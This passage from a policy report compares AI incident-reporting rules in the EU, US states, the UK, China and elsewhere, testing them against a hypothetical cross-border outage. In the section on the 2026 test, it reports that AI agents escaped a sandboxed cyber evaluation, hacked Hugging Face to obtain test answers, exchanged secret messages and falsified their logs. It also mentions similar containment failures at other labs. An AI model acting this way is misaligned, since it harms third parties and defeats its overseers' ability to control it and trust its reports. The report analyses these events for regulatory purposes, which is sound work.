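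A central office is better placed to notice that incidents in two countries have the same cause. But under EU rules, the AI Office only has to pass each report to the country where the provider or its legal representative is located. If a Californian company had its representative in Ireland and its system harmed people in France, the AI Office would have to tell the Irish authority but not the French one. A national authority that suspects such a provider of breaking the law can ask the AI Office to step in, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

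### General-purpose models

Article 55 suits cascades better because it applies to companies whose models many others build on. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes the potential to spread "at scale across the value chain", from a model's developer to the businesses and people downstream.

The article requires providers to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The article gives no deadline in days, but the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. The European Commission (2025) published the code in July 2025.

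Signing the Code is voluntary. In January 2026, the chapter's signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A provider that hasn't signed still has the duty under Article 55, but must show in some other way that it complies.

| | Article 73: high-risk systems | Article 55 and the Code: models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
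| Who receives the report | National authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for some systems | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |
| What starts the clock | Learning of the incident | Learning that the model was involved |
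| Later reports | Follow-up and final reports, with no fixed dates | Updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| Position in December 2026 | In force, but apparently without any systems to cover | In force and enforceable |

The five-day category covers cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so reports of theft give useful early warning of misuse that could spread.

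A weakness of the reporting rules is that the clock starts only when a provider learns that its model played a part in an incident. In the 30-hour outage, the Californian provider knows at once that its service has failed, but it does not know that a patient in France has come to harm, so its clock has not started. Signatories to the Code must therefore look for incidents in media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell the businesses and people who use their models how to report problems to the signatory or to the authorities. The hospital and its software supplier can then report what happened, but the Code does not oblige them to.

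Initial reports cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the model involved, the evidence of its role and the company's response. They must also describe the chain of events that led to the harm and any action the company recommends to the authorities, which could include a warning to other users. Later reports add a root cause analysis, including a description of the model outputs that contributed to the incident. This requirement suits incidents in which a model gave harmful answers better than those in which it stopped answering.

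Companies must also report patterns they can reasonably connect to the incident, including data on near misses. A near miss is not reportable by itself, so this information reaches the AI Office only after serious harm. In the 30-hour exercise, the defect that almost stopped the service two weeks earlier would not have required a report at the time.

Signatories may cover several similar serious incidents in one series of reports, as long as they meet the deadlines for the first. This saves paperwork and could help officials see a pattern, but each incident must already be serious on its own. If the same model caused a minor delay at each of ten hospitals, the Code has no rule for adding the delays together to count as one serious incident.

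The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Act legal notes that the template has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The Commission has also said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

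Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model, obtain access to it and order its recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The law firm Reed Smith also dates the start of formal enforcement to 2 August. The Omnibus gives the AI Office further powers over the AI systems it supervises, including inspections of company premises and daily penalties for companies that refuse to cooperate. Officials can use these powers to investigate an incident that a company has described badly, or one that it has not reported if they hear about it from someone else.

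The public may not hear about an incident. The Code sometimes requires companies to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model assessments, but neither it nor Article 73 requires them to publish incident reports. It is unclear whether any company has filed a report under either article, or whether any report has become public.

### Industry objections

Companies have complained most about vague definitions and duplicate reporting. The Act gives little or no explanation of many terms in its definition of a serious incident, and DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism that this makes it hard to set up a reporting process. Taylor Wessing (2025) named the risk of reporting the same incident twice as one of businesses' biggest concerns.

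In its draft, the Commission answers the first complaint with examples, which make "irreversible" much clearer. Other parts are still too vague to build a process on. Several lists end in placeholders, and a provider could argue for days about whether an outage had disrupted "social and economic activities". A company with two days to decide will probably either report too much or ask its lawyers to find a reason not to report.

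The Commission says that allowing incomplete first reports and making exceptions for companies that already report under other laws reduces the burden of reporting. It also defends a narrow reading of fundamental rights, arguing that authorities would otherwise receive reports that require no action. This is a fair concern, especially for authorities that are still being set up. But the Commission also wants Article 73 to work as an early warning system that reveals harmful patterns, which may consist of events that look unimportant individually.

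Letting a company file one report that every relevant authority could read would be a simpler way to reduce the burden, and the authorities would lose no information. The draft template only asks whether the provider has already reported the incident elsewhere and under which law, so officials can at least see when another authority has some of the information.

Researchers have raised the opposite objection, that the Act requires too little. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Act's definition of a serious incident rests mainly on harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. The paper also lists as an open question how to count harm from one model across many separate deployments. The Commission's draft does not answer this question. A provider whose model serves thousands of businesses would need an answer to decide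 whether it had one serious incident, a thousand small ones or nothing to report.

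## What US frontier AI laws require companies to report

The duties to report AI incidents come from three state laws, because Congress has not passed a general AI law and CIRCIA, the federal law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, is not specific to AI. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

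### Who has to report in California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

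In the 30-hour outage, only the Californian provider could have a duty under this law, because the payment firms, the hospital and the software company that built the referral tool use the model but did not train it.

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the law penalises only large developers for failing to, even if a smaller company's model is very powerful. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. The legislature recognised part of this problem, writing that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

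### The four reportable events

SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

1. "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if someone suffers "death or bodily injury" as a result
2. harm that occurs when a "catastrophic risk", as the law defines it, becomes reality
3. "loss of control of a frontier model", if this kills or physically injures someone
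4. a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that company, if this happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and also "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

Summaries of the law often add damage to property to the first item. That version appears in California's *Labor Code section 1107*, which SB 53 created to protect whistleblowers. The definition there helps determine which employees the law protects, not what a company must report. If thieves copied a model's weights and used the model to empty bank accounts without injuring anyone, the theft would not be reportable under the first item. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company that has signed the code would have five days to report it.

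"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

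The 30-hour outage fits none of the four items. It would probably not be reportable even if a patient died because of a late referral. Nobody had tampered with the model's weights, and "loss of control", which the law doesn't define, would be an odd description of a service that has simply stopped.

### Deadlines, contents and secrecy

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's disaster response, within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or another public safety agency, within 24 hours.

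SB 53's 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, which in most cases means that someone has already been hurt. A developer that learned of a dangerous theft before anyone was harmed would not have to report it within 24 hours. Because developers can send the 24-hour warning to the police instead, the Office of Emergency Services may not hear about the most urgent cases any sooner than less urgent ones, which developers have 15 days to report.

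The report can be very short. The reporting form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law does not require a root cause or a list of affected customers, sectors or countries. A developer that later learns more may amend its report but does not have to, whereas the EU's code requires regular updates.

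Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal that developers use, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The French hospital could in principle use it to report that its referral tool had failed. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's, so reports from the people most likely to notice downstream harm may go unreviewed.

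Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office or the Attorney General may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The listed recipients do not include other states, foreign governments or the developer's customers. A German financial supervisor, for example, would have to rely on US federal officials to pass on a warning, and the best-known recent federal arrangement for sharing incidents abroad is a channel with China.

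From 1 January 2027, the office must also give the legislature and the governor a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Anonymity will be hard to preserve, since few companies train models of this size and an unusual incident may reveal which developer was involved. A report vague enough to prevent that may do little to help a hospital decide which supplier to worry about.

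Large developers must also report when no incident has occurred. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries could give officials some warning about a model before its release, but the law sets no minimum standard for the assessments.

### New York and Illinois

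The other two states copied California's definition of a critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) found that the definitions in all three laws are identical. New York set a much shorter reporting deadline. Its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
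|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Trigger | Any of the four critical safety incidents | The same four |
| Clock | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour warnings, an appropriate authority such as the police | An office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million for a first violation |

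Illinois also requires reports to a state authority, but its main innovation is the use of independent audits to check the companies' own accounts. Large developers must undergo an audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor examining a company's records could find an incident that the company had decided not to report, though perhaps many months after it happened.

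A developer that operates in both California and New York will in practice have to meet the 72-hour deadline. This helps anyone responding to an incident, but only if the event meets the definition of a reportable incident. California, New York and Illinois share that definition, so an event that falls outside it in one state will generally fall outside it in the others.

*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that none of the three laws specifies what investigation should follow a report or what evidence the company must keep. The EU's AI Act at least requires notice before changes that could affect an inquiry. Sharing reports between states is also undeveloped. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing one state's confidential reports with the others through a secure platform that financial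 regulators already have.

### The test of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off safeguards that normally block dangerous requests and confined the models to an isolated environment without internet access. The models escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, apparently to find the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena write that the models seem to have done this without express human instructions, and that one of them was an unreleased model more powerful than any available to the public.

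Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. According to the Californian broadcaster KQED, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the test. During those days, Hugging Face did not know the source of the attack, and OpenAI had not realised that its models had attacked anyone. The tabletop exercise on the 30-hour outage recreates this difficulty by splitting information between tables.

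LawAI (2026), an American institute for law and AI, lists Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute among the other organisations that announced serious failures to contain AI agents in the same few weeks. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that systems at Anthropic and Meta had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' working systems. Reuters then linked OpenAI to an earlier incident, in May, in which agents took over a German website.

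Most of what the public knows about the Hugging Face breach comes from OpenAI and from investigators it chose to admit. METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, reported in late August that about 700 agents had taken part. Their access covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They had also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and repaired the damage, which are the questions a regulator would normally ask first.

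At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

### Which element was missing

In the quoted answer, Snow does not explain which part of the definition the breach failed to meet. Under the statute, the items on model weights and loss of control both require death or injury, and nobody had reported either. The breach therefore did not qualify under those items, even though many people would say that OpenAI had lost control of its models.

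The item on catastrophic harm comes closer to applying. The models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which the law lists, but the damage was far below $1 billion or 50 serious injuries.

Deception is the remaining item and the only one that does not require harm. A company has to report it only if all three of its elements are present.

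The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was possible but unclear, because the models might simply have been using every available means to complete the task. The evidence became stronger a month later, when METR's investigation found that the agents had left each other secret messages and had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which is hard to describe as anything other than an attempt to deceive whoever reads the logs.

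The deception must also have taken place outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exception is narrower than some accounts of SB 53 imply, so the breach is not excluded just because it began during an evaluation. OpenAI designed the test to find out whether its models could hack a target in a controlled environment, and there is no sign that it also meant to test whether they would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena conclude that this requirement was arguably met too.

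Arnold and Llerena consider the last element, that the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", the hardest to satisfy, because an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of one that kills dozens of people. One can reasonably respond that a model that escapes from its test and attacks a third party has shown that it will do what the law's definition of catastrophic risk describes, and that a more valuable target might have suffered far more. But the law gives no baseline for measuring an increase, so a developer that already rated its model as highly dangerous could say that the incident only confirmed its estimate.

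The missing element is most likely the increase in catastrophic risk, but if a court had to decide the question, the falsified logs would make OpenAI's position harder to defend than it looked in July.

Under either reading, a developer has to report an incident only if it shows increased risk, and the developer makes that judgment itself. Without the report, officials can't check the judgment, because only the developer has the details they need. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

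The EU's rules do not fully solve this problem. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two other incidents from 2026, one at RubyGems in May and one at an Australian government health portal in June. OpenAI did not report the first and has not said whether it reported the second to the EU's AI Office. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the scope of the EU's reporting duty is unclear.

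### Calls to strengthen SB 53

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the OpenAI case. It would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, after critics had called its concerns hypothetical. Wiener told Mission Local that "we were right, and the critics were wrong". He was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in being proved right. His argument about audits is still good, because auditors with a legal right of entry would not have had to accept OpenAI's conditions.

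Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year from 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, so a change to the definition of a critical safety incident would have to start in the legislature.

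OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed but has since asked for a stronger law. On 22 August, it called on California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation and to strengthen cybersecurity rules, according to *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026). Around that time, the company said that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and that it had paused some internal work on the model (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that none of the summer's incidents had triggered SB 53 and that OpenAI had disclosed its own incident.

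Monitoring during evaluation would cover the stage when the July breach happened, but it would not by itself make such a breach reportable. OpenAI could detect every escape within minutes and still conclude that none demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report thefts of model weights and losses of control even if nobody is hurt, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or a failure of safeguards. A state agency could adjust the list as the technology changes and demand more information after a serious event. To limit the burden on companies, they suggest allowing a simple notice during an emergency, with a full report once it is over, and periodic reports for less urgent events.

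A rule limited to models that act without authorisation on someone else's systems would have covered the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and produced only a handful of reports over the summer. Requiring AI companies to report every security problem could overwhelm the Office of Emergency Services, but Arnold and Llerena are not proposing that.

### Is transparency enough?

Two think-tank reports published that autumn defend such laws, for somewhat different reasons. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right first step because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. On this view, a state should make companies publish their safety commitments and hold them to those commitments, but let the companies decide what to commit to.

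*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), puts more weight on checking. It describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and government bodies verify what they say. It calls the law "a critical first step" and says California still has to get better at evaluating models and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also lists how to sort incident reports among the early choices that will shape how the law works for years. One of its authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which must make that choice.

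The July breach supports Carnegie's emphasis. A transparency law was in force and the company had disclosed the breach publicly, but the state had no right to a report that might have answered the questions OpenAI had asked investigators not to examine. The American Enterprise Institute's argument about rules going out of date also applies to SB 53's list of reportable incidents. Most of the law lets companies describe their own methods, but the statute fixes this list, which was out of date within seven months of taking effect.

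Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticized SB 53 more harshly before it took effect, arguing that without compulsory outside checks, the state would enforce the law only in egregious cases. The advocacy group also objected that the law sets no minimum safety standard, so a company could meet its duty to publish a safety framework by announcing that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks.

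### Federal bills and the fight over state law

Members of Congress have proposed several national schemes. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, in early June 2026, the same week that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation and the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI. The GW Regulatory Studies Center explains that the draft would require an independent third party to assess frontier models. The draft would also give companies 15 days to report an incident, as California does. Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, from the same month, would also create a federal reporting duty.

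A later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would shorten the deadline to 72 hours and create a public register of large frontier developers. Its most important difference from the state laws is what triggers a report. Like SB 53, it defines four kinds of critical safety incident, but three of them require no harm, compared with only one in SB 53. A federal law like this would be more likely to cover the next escape from a test, provided its other conditions were easier to meet than a required increase in catastrophic risk.

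The proposals are now part of a dispute over whether federal law should override, or "preempt", state AI laws. According to Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus*, the Trump administration's March 2026 policy framework asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would replace state rules, after two earlier attempts in Congress had failed. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law is worth having only if it replaces the state laws, because differing state rules are costly and confusing.

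The patchwork of state laws is less of a burden for incident reporting than this suggests. The three states use the same definition, so a company needs only one procedure for recognising an incident and can work to the shortest deadline. The consulting firm KPMG (2026) says the state laws could together become a de facto national standard. The better argument for a federal law is that one national office would receive every report, so it would be more likely than three state offices to notice that several incidents had the same cause.

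In a later proposal, Americans for Responsible Innovation says that a federal law should displace state rules on frontier AI only if it is strong, and even then only the rules that serve the same purpose.

SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that follows the designated federal requirements would be treated as complying with the state law, and one that breaks them would also be in violation in California. Companies would then not have to report twice. But the federal rules do not have to require that any reports go to California, so the state could end up enforcing a reporting requirement without seeing the reports.

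The November 2026 elections have not settled the matter. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects members of the new Congress to want stricter AI regulation than the president does, and the president could veto any bill they pass.

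## Cybersecurity and sector rules that also catch AI failures

An AI failure that falls outside every AI law may still be reportable because of what it disrupts. Banks, hospitals, power companies and cloud providers must report serious problems with their computer systems, and most of these duties apply whether the cause was an AI model or a flooded server. If a bank's fraud-screening model fails and customers cannot pay, the bank may have to report the disruption to its supervisor, but the report may not mention AI.

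The AI laws mostly apply to whoever built the model or product, while cybersecurity and sector rules mostly apply to the organisation whose service failed. That organisation is often the first to see the harm but may know little about the model involved.

### DORA's test for a major incident

The EU's DORA, the law behind the penetration tests on banks, requires financial firms to report major incidents in their information and communication technology. The test is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024). An incident can be major only if it affects a critical service, such as payments or another service that needs a licence. If an intruder has broken into the systems behind that service and could cause a loss of data, the incident is major without further conditions. Any other incident must meet at least two of six thresholds:

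- **Clients and transactions:** more than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 of them; more than 30% of the financial counterparts involved; more than 10% of a normal day's transactions by number or value; or any client or counterpart whose difficulties could matter to the wider market
- **Reputation:** media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, a likely breach of regulatory requirements, or a likely loss of clients that would materially affect the business
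- **Duration:** an incident longer than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime in a system that supports a critical function
- **Geography:** an impact in two or more EU member states
- **Data:** damage to the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data that affects the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements
- **Cost:** losses above €100,000

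Some of these thresholds are easy to meet. Any media coverage meets the one for reputation, so if a bank cannot approve payments for three hours and a newspaper reports it, the incident is major. A model can also cause a major incident without going offline. If it wrongly declines 12% of a bank's card payments for two days, the incident exceeds the thresholds for transactions and duration.

The bank might still dispute that second case by arguing that a badly trained model doesn't meet DORA's definition of an incident, which is something that compromises the security of a firm's systems. That definition fits an outage or a break-in much better than a series of poor decisions.

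Gomez and colleagues see DORA's thresholds as a workable middle ground between the two main AI laws. The EU AI Act uses terms such as "serious harm" that a developer can't easily measure, while California's SB 53 sets its thresholds so high that a data breach causing documented psychological harm to 10,000 people would fall below them. The same breach at a small payment firm could easily affect more than 10% of its clients, which is one of DORA's thresholds.

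### Adding up small incidents

DORA also has an aggregation rule, which the AI laws lack. A firm must treat several smaller incidents as one major incident if they happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the test. Firms must check for such patterns every month, although the smallest are exempt.

Suppose a bank uses an outside AI model to approve payments, and the model fails for 90 minutes in March and another 90 minutes in May, costing the bank €60,000 each time. Neither failure alone passes the threshold for downtime or cost. Together they amount to three hours and €120,000, which passes both, so the bank would have to report them as one major incident if it found that they had the same cause.

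The rule applies within a single firm. If the model failed once for 90 minutes and ten banks each lost €60,000, no bank would have recurring incidents to add up, and DORA does not require the banks to combine their losses. The Commission says the rule exists because repeated incidents can reveal weaknesses in a firm's own risk management, which explains why it does not add up losses across firms.

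### DORA's three reports

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) requires a firm to report a major incident in three stages. The initial notification is due within four hours of the firm classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm became aware of it. A bank that notices a problem at 09:00 on Monday and classifies it as major at 13:00 must report by 17:00. If it classifies the problem at 08:00 on Tuesday instead, it must report by 09:00, when the 24 hours end.

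A bank that takes longer than 24 hours to classify an incident has four hours from the time of classification to submit its first report. This is fair to a firm that discovers late how serious the incident is, but it also means that slow classification delays the report.

The initial notification is short because the firm is still dealing with the emergency. It describes the incident, lists the thresholds the incident met and the member states affected, and gives the origin if the firm knows it. An intermediate report follows within 72 hours of the initial notification, even if nothing has changed. It covers the business processes and infrastructure affected and any reports to other authorities, and the firm must update it when normal service returns. The final report is due a month after the latest intermediate one and gives the root cause and the costs. One report may cover several firms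 if it names each one, which could be useful when a shared supplier fails.

Under the European Union's *DORA regulation* (2022), reports go to the national financial authority, which must immediately pass those from the largest banks to the European Central Bank. If an incident has a root cause or significant effect in another member state, that state's financial authorities receive the details without anonymisation. A supervisor in Paris could therefore learn which German firm had failed and why, as long as someone had recognised the connection.

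### NIS2 and essential services

The European Union's broader *NIS 2 directive* (2022) covers hospitals, power companies, railways, water suppliers and cloud providers. Financial firms generally report under DORA instead. Because NIS 2 is a directive, each member state writes it into national law, and ENISA warns that the details may vary between countries.

An incident is reportable if it has caused, or is capable of causing, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation or considerable damage to other people. If a hospital's AI bed-management system failed on a quiet night and staff coped, the hospital might still have to report it because the same failure could have caused severe disruption on a busy night. Unlike under the AI Act, the disruption does not have to be irreversible.

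The directive gives no numbers, so each organisation has to judge what "severe" means. A separate Commission regulation of 2024 sets numerical thresholds for digital companies. For example, a complete outage of a cloud service counts as a significant incident if it lasts more than 30 minutes. The regulation also has an aggregation rule much like DORA's, but based on financial loss alone. An AI developer that sells access to its model over the internet may count as a cloud provider, though the directive was written before such services were common and does not mention them.

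Reporting again has three main stages:

1. **Early warning, within 24 hours of becoming aware.** The organisation indicates whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could have effects in other countries.
2. **Incident notification, within 72 hours of becoming aware.** This gives a first assessment of the severity and impact, with any technical traces of an attack.
3. **Final report, within a month of the notification.** This covers the probable root cause, the measures taken and any cross-border impact. If the incident is still going on, the organisation sends a progress report and completes the final one within a month of dealing with the incident.

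The reports go to a national computer security incident response team or another authority. It should reply within 24 hours of the early warning where possible, and give advice if the organisation wants it. This gives an overstretched hospital a practical reason to report early. Where appropriate, the organisation must also tell its own customers about an incident that is likely to affect the service they receive. That warning could reach dependent organisations sooner than one sent through a government.

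If an incident concerns two or more member states, the authorities must, where appropriate, inform the other affected states and ENISA without undue delay. If it crosses sectors, they must also give the relevant information to the country's single point of contact, an office that handles liaison. Both steps depend on someone realising that the incident has crossed a border or a sector, and a hospital that sees only its own stalled software has no particular reason to report the incident as cross-border.

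NIS2 is also more open to near-miss reports than the AI laws. Organisations may report near misses voluntarily without taking on additional obligations, though authorities may deal with compulsory reports first. ENISA receives anonymised summaries of all these reports every three months, which helps it study trends but is far too late for managing an outage.

### The American rule is still waiting

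The United States has nothing as broad in force. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but it won't bind companies until CISA completes a detailed rule. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025, and in July 2026 it expected to finish in September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October. The review was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

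Once the rule takes effect, the critical infrastructure organisations it covers will have to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

CIRCIA may cover fewer accidental AI failures than the European laws do. American federal law defines a cyber incident as an event that endangers information or a system "without lawful authority". That definition covers break-ins, but it may not cover a failure caused by a developer installing a defective update on its own model, because the developer has the authority to install it.

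The form CISA introduced on 9 November for voluntary reports has a similar emphasis. People filing a report indicate whether the incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider threat, and describe activity in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. CISA hopes better data will help it connect incidents that would otherwise look separate. This could work well for a campaign of AI-enabled attacks, because the same method would appear under the same name in each report. But if two hospitals were affected because their AI supplier broke down without being attacked, few of the form's options would fit. CISA's staff cuts also leave fewer people to connect incidents.

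### The UK and China

After leaving the EU, the UK kept the EU's older rules, which date from 2018 and give operators of essential services 72 hours to report an incident. In November 2025 the government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which would bring the British rules closer to NIS2. An organisation would send a first notification within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72 hours. It would send each one to its sector regulator and, at the same time, to the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority. Many of the new duties depend on further regulations, so passing the bill would not by itself change what companies must report.

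The bill would extend the rules to large data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. Like cloud providers, these companies would have to notify customers likely to be harmed by an incident. Regulators could also designate a company as a "critical supplier" if its failure could seriously disrupt essential services. This could cover an AI developer that many hospitals or power companies rely on, but only if regulators identified the dependency before the failure. Reporting depends on an incident's impact in the UK, so one that mainly hurt a British company's customers in France might not have to be reported.

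China sets much shorter reporting deadlines. Its national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025 and sort incidents into four grades. Organisations must report incidents in the top three grades, the lowest of which is "relatively major". An incident reaches that grade if, for example, it causes direct losses above 5 million yuan or leaks the personal data of more than a million people. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell their sector's authority and the police. Central government bodies have two hours to report. Most other organisations have four hours to tell the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator.

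A sector authority that learns of an incident in the two highest grades must inform the Cyberspace Administration and the national police ministry within half an hour. The measures cover software defects and equipment failures as well as attacks, so an AI outage could qualify. Operators must also contractually require the companies that run or protect their systems to report incidents to them promptly.

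A one-hour deadline gives officials a chance to act while a failure is still spreading, but an operator can't know much after an hour. Initial reports are therefore likely to contain more wrong guesses about the cause than European reports that arrive the next day.

| Rule | Trigger | First clock | Recipient | Does cross-border effect count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA (EU, finance) | A critical service is affected, and either an intruder could cause data loss or the incident meets two of six thresholds | 4 hours from classification, normally within 24 hours of awareness | National financial authority | Yes: impact in two member states is one of the thresholds |
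| NIS2 (EU, essential services) | Actual or possible severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | 24 hours | National incident response team or other authority | Not needed for the trigger, but the early warning must flag it |
| CIRCIA (US, final rule pending) | A qualifying cyber incident at a covered organisation | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments | CISA | No separate test in the 2024 proposal |
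| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK, as introduced) | Actual or likely significant impact in the UK | 24 hours | Sector regulator and National Cyber Security Centre | No: the test is impact in the UK |
| National reporting measures (China) | An incident graded "relatively major" or higher | 1, 2 or 4 hours, depending on the organisation | Sector authority and police, or a cyberspace office | No separate test |

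### How twenty other jurisdictions do it

Most countries have no company that trains the most advanced models, so they have to govern AI that someone else built. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty such jurisdictions, including the EU, the UK, Japan, India and Brazil. It covers laws, guidance, strategies and bills up to July 2026, and records where rules are missing as well as where they exist.

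For serious incidents, they found 27 operative provisions and 78 confirmed absences. "Operative" is a generous label, because it covers recommendations and several promises to build a reporting system later. Eight jurisdictions, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan, had no duty to report serious incidents. France and Germany had none beyond EU law.

The researchers checked each provision for a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Only three provisions had both a deadline and a consequence. Two were in the EU AI Act, and the third was a Brazilian rule that gives courts 72 hours to report problems with their own generative AI. Outside the EU, no provider of a general-purpose model had a binding duty to report serious incidents.

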